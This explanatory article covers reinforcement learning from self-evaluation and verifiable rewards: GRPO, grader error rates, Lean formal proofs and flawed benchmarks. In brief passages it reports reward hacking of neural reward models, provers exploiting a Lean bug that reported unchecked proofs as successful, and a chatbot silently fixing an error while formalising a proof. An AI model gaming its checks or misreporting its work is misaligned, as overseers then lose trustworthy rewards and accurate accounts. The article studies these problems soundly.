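# Reinforcement learning with self-evaluation in language models: why answers are hard to verify automatically outside mathematics, code and games

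## What does it mean to train a language model on its own evaluations?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers first set the parameters by training the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then adjust them so that the model gives useful answers. Reinforcement learning is one way to make this later adjustment. The model answers a prompt, something assigns the answer a number, called the reward, and an algorithm changes the parameters so that answers with high rewards become more probable. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that turns a prompt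 into a probability distribution over answers.

Reinforcement learning works only as well as the reward it uses. A short program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem against the known result, but no program can do the same for a legal memo or a meeting summary. One proposal for such tasks is to let the model being trained score its own answers. This would require little extra work, since the model is already running and nobody has to write an answer key. However, whatever led the model to a wrong answer may also lead it to score that answer highly.

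### One training step

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) includes a word problem about a family that orders a 10-dollar appetizer and four entrees at 20 dollars each, then tips 20 percent of the total. The family spends 108 dollars in all, but one of the model's attempts leaves out the appetizer and arrives at 96.

A training step begins with sampling. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and because it draws its tokens at random, the answers differ. Suppose it writes eight, of which two end in 108 and six in something else, and a grader gives 1 to each right answer and 0 to each wrong one. The standard algorithm for what follows is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It converts each reward into an "advantage":

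$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\mu$ is the mean of the rewards in the group, and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If two out of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

Then comes the update. For every answer, the algorithm works out which change to the parameters would make that answer more probable, multiplies the change by the answer's advantage, and averages over the group:

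$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

In this formula $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $x$ the prompt, $y_i$ an answer, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$. A positive advantage raises an answer's probability and a negative one lowers it. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, including tokens in any unnecessary steps before the final 108. GRPO also limits how much credit a single step can give for changing an answer's probability, and penalizes the policy for moving away from an earlier copy of itself. The process then repeats with new prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run of 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of more than five million graded answers.

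GRPO saves a good deal of computing by subtracting the group's mean reward. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, instead trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. However, a group changes GRPO's policy only if its rewards differ. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the update equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between two average directions, one for the accepted answers and one for the rejected. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ when the grader accepts $k$ of the group's $G$ answers. It peaks at an even split and falls to zero when the grader accepts all of them or none. If the policy solves a problem one time in twenty, about two thirds of its groups of eight will contain no right answer and leave the parameters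 unchanged. For a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight produce no update.

Neither formula contains the truth about the restaurant bill. They contain only the reward. Let the grader make one mistake, then, and accept an answer that ends in 96:

| | Grader accepts only the two right answers | Grader also accepts one wrong answer |
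|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Advantage of each right answer | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| Advantage of the answer "96" | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| Advantage of each other wrong answer | −0.58 | −0.77 |

The update now reinforces the wrong answer exactly as strongly as the right ones, and a third of the group's total positive advantage belongs to it. A harder problem makes the mistake worse. If all eight answers are wrong, a faultless grader leaves the policy unchanged, whereas a grader that accepts one of them gives it an advantage of +2.65. That is the highest value possible in a group of eight, and the group contains no right answer to pull the other way. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, put the general point briefly: GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, false positives included. (A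 verifier is whatever decides that an answer is acceptable, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it lets through.)

### Where the score can come from

The most dependable scores come from a program that tests the answer itself, so nobody needs to know a good answer beforehand. A test suite runs code, a proof checker goes through a formal proof line by line, and the rules of chess determine who won.

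A program can also compare the answer with a reference answer, such as the 108 dollars above. Most mathematics training works this way. In the DeepSeek run, the model had to put its final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could check it. For programming problems, the code had to pass prepared tests. Training on scores that a program computes is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024) coined the term and described the method as ordinary training from human feedback, but with a verification function in place of the learned reward model.

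For these tasks, RLVR replaced human feedback as the source of reward. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write a rule for it, but they cannot grade five million answers. So developers collect a limited number of comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a network that scores answers by predicting human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in three steps in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, they trained a model directly on example answers written by contractors. Next, contractors ranked answers that models had written, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the policy to score well with the reward model. The policy's reward is therefore a prediction of what people would prefer, rather than a person's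 judgment of each answer.

The grader can also be another language model, usually called an LLM judge, prompted with the question, the answer and perhaps a rubric (a written list of criteria). In practice, LLM judges and reward models overlap. For general requests that no rule could check, DeepSeek trained a "helpful" reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model supplied the preferences by comparing each pair four times. A reward meant to represent human preference may therefore contain little direct human judgment.

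The remaining source of scores is the policy itself. *Self-evaluation* covers any score for an answer that comes from the model that wrote it, and there are three quite different ways to get one.

### Three forms of self-evaluation

The most direct form of self-evaluation is a stated verdict, in which the model answers and a second prompt asks it whether the answer is right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and an answer it had proposed, then recorded the probability it gave to that answer being true, which they called P(True). For the restaurant bill, a useful P(True) would be high for 108 and low for 96. The verdicts did separate right answers from wrong ones, although the task was relatively hard because models tend to judge their own samples more plausible. A verdict can also be a mark or a ranking of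 two answers. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, lists several methods of this type, including Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which the generating model scores its own outputs.

Confidence needs no second prompt. In writing an answer, the policy has already assigned a probability to each token, and the trainer can turn those probabilities into a reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, catalogue five formulas for doing so. One of them averages the logarithm of the token probabilities:

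$$r = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the probabilities that the policy gave to each of them in turn. An answer whose tokens each had probability 0.9 scores about −0.11, and one whose tokens each had probability 0.5 scores about −0.69. The arithmetic of the bill does not enter into it, so a fluent derivation of 96 can outscore a halting derivation of 108. P(True) is a probability as well, but it is the probability of a verdict on a finished answer. Confidence in the present sense is the probability of the answer's own words.

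In the agreement method, the policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer earns a reward if it matches the most frequent one. Huang and colleagues print three attempts at the restaurant problem, which end in 108, 96 and 108, so the vote favours the right total. If two of the three had left out the appetizer, the vote would have favoured 96. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the majority answer is "not necessarily a correct answer". *Semantic Voting* (2025) also describes the technique as strictly limited to tasks with exactly comparable answers, such as arithmetic and multiple choice. Two legal memos will almost never match word for word, so the basic method doesn't work for the kind of task where graders are hardest to find.

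Papers on "self-improvement" use all three forms, and a result for one may not hold for another. He et al. classify both confidence and agreement as intrinsic rewards, and leave out methods in which a model grades its own open-ended answers.

In all three cases, the grader changes during training. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) explain this for stated verdicts in *Soft-SVeRL*. If the verifier is separate and fixed, the policy can raise its reward only by producing answers that the verifier already scores highly. But if the policy and verifier share parameters, every update to one also updates the other, so the reward can rise because the verdicts have become more lenient, while the answers are no better. Similarly, a policy that always gives the same answer with probability 1 gets a perfect score for both confidence and agreement, whatever the answer is.

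### From self-play to verifiable rewards

Game-playing programs are the classic precedent for a system that improves by itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which was given only the rules, started from random play, and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. Its network evaluated its own positions by estimating the expected result of the game from any point. At the end of each game, the rules scored the final position as −1, 0 or +1, and training pulled the earlier estimates towards that score. A model that evaluates its own legal memo has no such outside correction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed goals for which a reward is hard to write down. People compared video clips one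 or two seconds long, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ouyang and colleagues later applied the approach to language models, covering a broad range of requests. Their contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Training on self-filtered answers also dates from 2022. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that ended in the reference answer, trained the model on it, and repeated the cycle. They showed that this approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues then dropped the reference answers. They sampled 32 solutions to each question from a model with 540 billion parameters, kept those that reached the majority answer, and trained the model on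 them. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, both measured with majority voting at test time. This was early evidence that a model can improve by training on its own evaluations, though only on tasks with short, definite answers, where an answer key would have been easy to get.

DeepSeekMath introduced GRPO in 2024 but still took its scores from a reward model. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 combined GRPO with rule-based rewards and made RLVR widely known. Its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) called RLVR the dominant paradigm for post-training reasoning models.

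DeepSeek's researchers kept neural reward models out of the reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training. In this failure, known as reward hacking, the measured reward rises without the improvement it is meant to reflect. For general requests, which they had no rule to score, they used preference-based rewards, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because they had found that longer training on them could lead to hacking. They name writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to construct, and describe scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open challenge. Kyars writes in *What is RLVR?*, the preface to a reference book on the method, that the more verifiable a task is, the more training can improve it, and calls writing "extremely unverifiable". Researchers still need to find something that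 can score such tasks when no program can, and to establish whether the model's own judgment is good enough.

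## Which tasks allow answers to be checked automatically?

Answers can be checked automatically when someone can write down complete criteria for a correct answer in advance. Board games, formal proofs and many programming problems allow this, as do some small mathematical problems that have no answer key.

### How the checks work

A chess program can list every legal move in a position. If the player to move has none, they have lost if their king is under attack, and otherwise the game is a draw. Go is a little harder to score automatically because human players usually stop once they agree which stones are dead, and a program can't rely on such an agreement. Silver and colleagues scored AlphaZero's games of Go by the Tromp–Taylor rules, which give a player one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection that connects only to their stones. These rules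 give a result for any final position, so AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself without a person judging any of the moves.

Formal proofs come closest to games. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematics so that a computer can check it, and AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, learned to prove theorems in it. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, illustrate the check with a tiny theorem: if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair, made up of a proof of P and a proof of Q. To prove the theorem, it is enough to write a function that takes any such pair and returns it in the opposite order:

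`fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`

Here `hp` is the proof of P and `hq` the proof of Q. The theorem requires a proof of Q followed by a proof of P, and Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, confirms that `hq` and `hp` match that order. If the author had forgotten to swap them, the kernel would have rejected the whole proof, because `hp` would be where a proof of Q belongs. Checking a long proof takes a great many comparisons like this one, none of which depends on whether the argument is elegant, or even whether anyone can follow it.

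People seldom write such expressions by hand. They give Lean short commands called tactics, each of which changes the list of remaining goals, and Lean assembles the expression from them. AlphaProof also uses tactics. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the remaining goals and suggests tactics, a search program tries the promising ones, and Lean either returns the new goals or reports an error. The attempt ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or the allotted computation runs out. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the longest branch counts. Branches of three and seven tactics therefore score −7, not −10, which rewards dividing a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

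Unlike a game, mathematics has no opening position from which self-play can generate all the training data, so Hubert and colleagues needed a supply of problems to train AlphaProof. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Mistranslations did little harm, because each was still a definite statement that AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving.

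At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, another model proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Unlike the contestants, AlphaProof had experts translate the problems into Lean by hand, and it trained for a further two to three days on variants of each problem it solved.

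The usual check for ordinary software is a set of tests. For a function that returns the median of a list, one test might check that it returns 2 for the list 3, 1, 2, and another that it returns 2.5 for 4, 1, 3, 2. A program that takes the middle element without sorting fails the first test, and one that sorts but has no rule for lists of even length fails the second. A program that crashes on an empty list can pass both, because neither test includes one. A Lean proof covers every case of its theorem, whereas tests only sample a program's behaviour, so some wrong programs pass.

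For some problems, a program can check an answer directly against the conditions in the question, without a proof, prepared tests or a known solution. One example is the puzzle of making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 with ordinary arithmetic. If a model proposes 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), a program can confirm that the expression uses each number once and that it equals 24, since 3 − 8 ÷ 3 is ⅓ and 8 ÷ ⅓ is 24.

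A program can also check an integral by differentiating it. Suppose the problem is to find a function whose derivative is $xe^x$, and a model answers $\frac{x^2}{2}e^x$. The program differentiates the answer, which gives $(x + \frac{x^2}{2})e^x$, and compares the result with $xe^x$ at a few random points. At $x = 0$ both are zero, so that point doesn't reveal the mistake. At $x = 1$ the values are 4.08 and 2.72, so the answer is wrong. The derivative of the correct answer, $(x-1)e^x$, equals $xe^x$ at every point. Matching at a few points doesn't prove that an answer is correct, but a wrong answer will rarely match at several.

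### What these tasks have in common

In all of these cases, a program can read a complete or nearly complete specification of what makes an answer right, such as the rules of chess or the Lean statement. The tests for the median function have gaps because they cover only part of the specification.

Whether an answer can be checked automatically depends more on the question than on the subject. A program can mark a multiple-choice question about law, but not a legal memo. Nemotron-CrossThink, a project described by He and colleagues, therefore collected questions on law, physics and social science from the web and converted them to multiple choice. The model is then rewarded for picking the right option, which is a much narrower skill than writing a memo. Mathematics also has many questions that no program can mark, such as whether a theorem is interesting or a definition is the natural one.

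The check must also take little enough computation to run millions of times, and it must give the same result each time. AlphaProof's main training phase used the equivalent of 4,000 specialized chips for 20 days, with Lean giving feedback on attempts at millions of problems. No panel of mathematicians could have checked that many attempts. Harald Helfgott announced a proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture (every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes) in 2013, and it eventually ran to more than 500 pages. According to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*, a formal verification came only in November 2026.

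Formal checks can also require a lot of computing power and memory. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, describes an attempt to check a 13-million-line AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the check needed a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. But anyone with such a machine can repeat the check.

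Finally, the result of the check must not depend on the model being trained. Training AlphaProof does not change which proofs Lean accepts. AlphaProof's network estimates how many more steps a proof will take, but Lean's results correct those estimates, as the rules of the game corrected AlphaZero's.

Even a checker with fixed rules can accept an invalid proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that could make a tactic called `apply?` report success although the kernel had never checked a finished proof. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained this way to exploit any loophole that raises the reward.

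### Proofs that came before understanding

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results written by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best solution than the standard method does, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless many other seemingly intractable problems are also easy. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the release, that the proof came with a Lean certificate and that almost nobody had yet understood any of the new proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and described its main construction as "some alien craziness". A human referee would probably have returned the paper immediately if it had come without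 Lean code.

Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends a conjecture about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann made in 1859. The formal proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take more than six months.

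About a third of OpenAI's October results had a formal proof, by Quanta Magazine's count. According to Xena, a sign error has already led to three retractions among the papers without one, which shows why the check is worth having.

Until recently, writing a formal proof took far too much work for most mathematics. Hales (2026) estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that formalizing the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic's models formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Quanta Magazine reports that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Formal checking is therefore available for far more of mathematics than it was when Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaProof, though a person is still needed for the first step, stating the theorem.

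### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot certify that the statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Xena gives a short Lean version that a hurried reader might well accept:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

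In Lean, however, the natural numbers `ℕ` include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and only an attempt to prove it would reveal the problem. It is more dangerous for a translator to leave out a hard part of the theorem, because what remains may be easy to prove, and Lean will then accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Some of these errors come from Lean's conventions. Every operation in Lean must return a value, so 2 divided by 0 is 0, and for natural numbers 2 minus 3 is also 0. A formula copied faithfully from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean.

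Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such errors in five widely used benchmarks, which are collections of formal statements for testing AI provers. They wrote programs that flag suspicious patterns, such as a division with no guarantee that the denominator isn't zero, and ran them on 13 released versions of the benchmarks. The programs produced 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, but in 398 cases the programs also proved mechanically that there was a defect, for example by finding concrete numbers that refute the supposed theorem or by showing that its assumptions contradict one another.

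These figures are not error rates. Seven of the 13 versions are variants of a single benchmark, miniF2F, so the same defect can appear several times. Half of the proven findings, 199 of 398, concern the use of axioms in one version of ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover may be able to get credit for a problem by citing the axiom. The largest collection, FormalMath, is perhaps more representative, with 141 proven findings across 5,560 problems.

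Defects like these can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with proven defects and corrected them by hand. Two provers had solved none of the original versions, which were impossible to prove. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. Statements that were too weak had raised scores, which fell when the researchers tested provers on a repaired version of the ProofNet benchmark.

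In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found discrepancies between the formal and ordinary-language statements in more than half of miniF2F's problems. They then tested models on the whole process of reading a problem in ordinary language, translating it into Lean and proving it. A model received credit only if its proof matched the original problem. The best accuracy was 40% on the original benchmark and 70% on their corrected one.

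Even in formal mathematics, the initial translation of a problem into formal language has no automatic check. A program would need a formal version of what the problem's author meant, and producing that version is the task itself, so people or language models have to check the translation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, asking about six types of error in each. It caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of those it flagged were real. It did worse still on mistranslations proper, which require an understanding of what the mathematics is about. Newer models are surely better at this, but their answers are still judgments.

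Mathematicians can test a formal statement indirectly by asking whether the difficulty of its proof fits the theorem. The AI system Aristotle resolved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős with a trivial proof, and nobody noticed until then that the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) uses this test to find faulty translations, and its AI auditor is told that a simpler proof or disproof "would be a wonderful outcome". The test can also count in a statement's favour. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem whose Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and considers the fact that Axiom's proof goes through the best evidence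 for them. A classification that omitted a group, or defined one wrongly, would most likely be false and so have no proof.

The Lean code released with a paper may not prove the paper's main result, so readers should check which theorem it proves. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October, and Xena counts about 38 for which the code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main result in these cases.

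The written argument may differ from the formal one even when the theorem is the same. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the error without saying so and returned a valid proof. Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function and its closest Lean counterpart needs five. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but argue that it gives no assurance that the written proof is correct. They also argue that faithfully translating mathematical text is, in general, harder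 than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. This claim concerns the worst case and doesn't indicate how often translators make mistakes in practice.

If Lean supplies the reward during training, the policy learns to write code that Lean accepts, but nothing checks any explanation it writes alongside the code.

### What is missing elsewhere

Most other work lacks a checker altogether, though not always for the same reason.

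Suppose a model reads a patient's records and estimates a 70% chance that the patient will survive the next five years. Nothing about the question is vague, and in five years a clerk could record the outcome. Training cannot wait that long for a reward, though, and one patient would prove little anyway, since a death is quite compatible with a correct estimate of 70%. What works is to score many forecasts by their squared distance from what happened. The penalty here is 0.09 if the patient lives and 0.49 if not. If the true chance of survival is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected penalty is

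$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

which is smallest when $q = p$, so over enough patients an accurate forecaster wins. Old medical records can supply the patients at once, provided that the model has not already seen how their cases ended and that treatment has not changed much since. For problems of this sort, the truth is available at a price in time or money.

A program can check an answer about an obscure historical fact only if someone has the correct answer to compare it with. For example, the name of the person who taught at a certain village school in 1790 may be in a parish register that nobody has scanned. Someone has to find the register, because waiting won't reveal the name. Asking the model again won't help either, since eight identical answers show only what the model tends to write. If the register has been destroyed, no training method will recover the name, and the best answer a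 model can give is "I don't know".

Maintainability is hard to check automatically because nobody can fully specify what makes code maintainable. Two billing programs can pass the same tests even if one stores the sales tax rate in a single place and the other repeats it in forty. When the rate changes, a programmer has to find and edit all forty lines in the second program. A developer can add rules against repeated constants and very long functions, but a model can satisfy every rule and still write code that is hard to maintain. A research plan is even harder to specify, because much of its value lies in choosing a question worth the effort.

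The usual remedy is a longer list of criteria for a judge to apply. Gupta and Joshi point out that the judge may still apply a criterion wrongly, or the criterion itself may be wrong. A more accurate judge reduces only the first kind of error. A Lean statement that does not match its intended meaning is like a wrong criterion, and even a perfect kernel cannot fix it.

There may be no single standard for judging short stories that could be written down. Two experienced editors can agree on everything that happens in a story and still disagree about whether it is good. Asking more readers measures the average preference more precisely but doesn't resolve the disagreement. Suppose 60% of readers prefer spare prose and 40% prefer ornate prose. A reward model that perfectly predicts the majority's choice will always score the spare story higher, and training on it will push the policy towards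 spare prose until the other 40% get nothing they like. There is a definite answer to predict only once someone decides whose taste the training should serve, perhaps that of one magazine's editor or of the individual user.

A legal memo can face several of these obstacles at once. A court may take years to rule on the memo's question, or may never rule if the parties settle. The decisive precedent may be one that nobody involved has heard of, and two good lawyers may disagree about how much caution the client needs. A program with access to a legal database can confirm that every cited case exists and that every quotation matches its source, but it cannot check whether the cases support the argument, which matters most to the client.

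## How accurate must a grader be for training to work?

Graders make mistakes even in mathematics and programming, yet training on their scores often works. Random mistakes mostly slow training down, even when there are many. Far fewer mistakes can ruin a run if they follow a pattern that the policy can learn to produce.

### The effect of random errors

Let $a$ be a grader's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and $b$ its false negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects. Assume for now that its errors are random, so that it accepts each wrong answer with probability $a$ and rejects each right answer with probability $b$.

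If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, right answers earn $1-b$ on average and wrong answers earn $a$. When a share $s$ of the policy's answers is right, the mean reward is $m = s(1-b) + (1-s)a$. GRPO subtracts this mean from every reward, which on average leaves

$$\text{for a right answer:}\quad (1-b) - m = (1-s)(1-a-b)$$

$$\text{for a wrong answer:}\quad a - m = -s(1-a-b)$$

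A perfect grader would leave $1-s$ and $-s$. Random errors therefore multiply both by the same number:

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

This is the difference between how often the grader accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the update's size but not its direction.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how this affects a whole training run. If $J$ is positive, right answers become more common until wrong ones almost disappear, provided the policy sometimes finds a right answer. If $J$ is zero, the grader is no better than a coin toss and the policy drifts. If $J$ is negative, the grader rewards wrong answers more often than right ones and the policy gets steadily worse. To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python and deliberately corrupted some of the test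 results. Its accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was above zero and fell when it was below.

In theory, then, even a very inaccurate grader can be good enough. A grader that accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.1, and would eventually train the policy as well as a perfect grader, but more slowly.

Real runs have limited compute, though. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that letting two small models try each problem more often did not close the accuracy gap caused by corrupted rewards. This doesn't refute the theory, because more attempts per problem are not the same as more training steps, but it suggests that recovering the lost accuracy takes a lot of compute. Gupta and Joshi also point out that GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the policy stops learning short of perfection, at a level that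 depends on $J$.

### Why hard problems need a better grader

Gupta and Joshi cite measurements of one LLM verifier on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. It accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so its $J$ is about 0.50. Here is what those rates would mean for 1,000 answers to moderately hard problems, of which the policy gets 20% right, and 1,000 answers to very hard ones, of which it gets 2% right:

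| | 20% of answers right | 2% of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 168 | 17 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 269 | 329 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 38% | 5% |
| Average lead in advantage of a right answer over a wrong one, perfect grader | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| The same lead with this grader | 1.0 | 1.1 |

On the very hard problems, 19 out of 20 accepted answers are wrong. For half of them to be right, the grader's false positive rate would have to fall from 33.6% to 1.7%.

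The last two rows show how grading errors affect the training signal, assuming large groups of answers. When nearly every answer is wrong, a perfect grader gives nearly every answer a 0, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it gives the rare right answer a very large advantage. A grader with many false positives gives more 1s, which raises the standard deviation and shrinks that advantage. This grader preserves 40% of a right answer's lead on the moderately hard problems but only 15% on the very hard ones.

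False negatives harm training much less than false positives when right answers are rare. Suppose one grader never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 33.6% of right ones, while another never rejects a right answer but accepts 33.6% of wrong ones. Both have a $J$ (true positive rate minus false positive rate) of 0.664. When 2% of answers are right, the rewards for right answers exceed those for wrong ones by an average of 5.8 standard deviations with the first grader, but only 1.4 with the second.

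Experiments show a smaller difference in the same direction. In the Python experiments by Rad and colleagues, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With $J$ at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A 10% false negative rate lowered the model's average over six benchmarks from 48.4 to 47.8, and a 10% false positive rate lowered it to 46.8.

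### How often real graders are wrong

Rule-based mathematics checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they do reject some right ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on four training datasets. The checkers' precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, was at least 0.99. Their recall, the share of right answers that they accept, averaged between 0.86 and 0.93, so they rejected 7 to 14% of right answers. In one case, the reference answer was π/4 and a checker rejected the same angle written as 45°. Recall was lower for stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers, and it fell to between 0.35 and 0.58 on general science questions.

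A checker's settings can matter as much as its design. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms and ran them through four configurations of widely used checkers. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. The audit also found that one checker's rules could wrongly accept an answer that was off by one if the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

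Software tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, which a model must fix by editing the code. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human developers changed for their own fix, so, as *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains, a model's fix can break something else and still pass. Some tests also fail to check fully whether the original problem was fixed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a curve-fitting function that had to handle missing data. Its test covered only the case in which both the x and the y values had gaps, so an incorrect fix passed.

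That paper reported false passes in 5.3% of tasks. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) then wrote stronger tests for half of the tasks and found many more wrong fixes. Their tests rejected about one in five of the previously passing fixes from the 30 leading systems, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

One in five accepted fixes was wrong, but the false positive rate, the share of wrong fixes that the tests accept, is higher. The top system had 394 accepted fixes, of which 311 passed the stronger tests. If those tests are right, 189 of its 500 attempts were failures and the original tests accepted 83 of them, a false positive rate of about 44%. Better tests let far fewer wrong programs through. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests, whose organizers design tests specifically to catch wrong solutions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports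 that reviewers found mistakes in only 4 out of 216 programs that were based on LiveCodeBench and had passed their tests.

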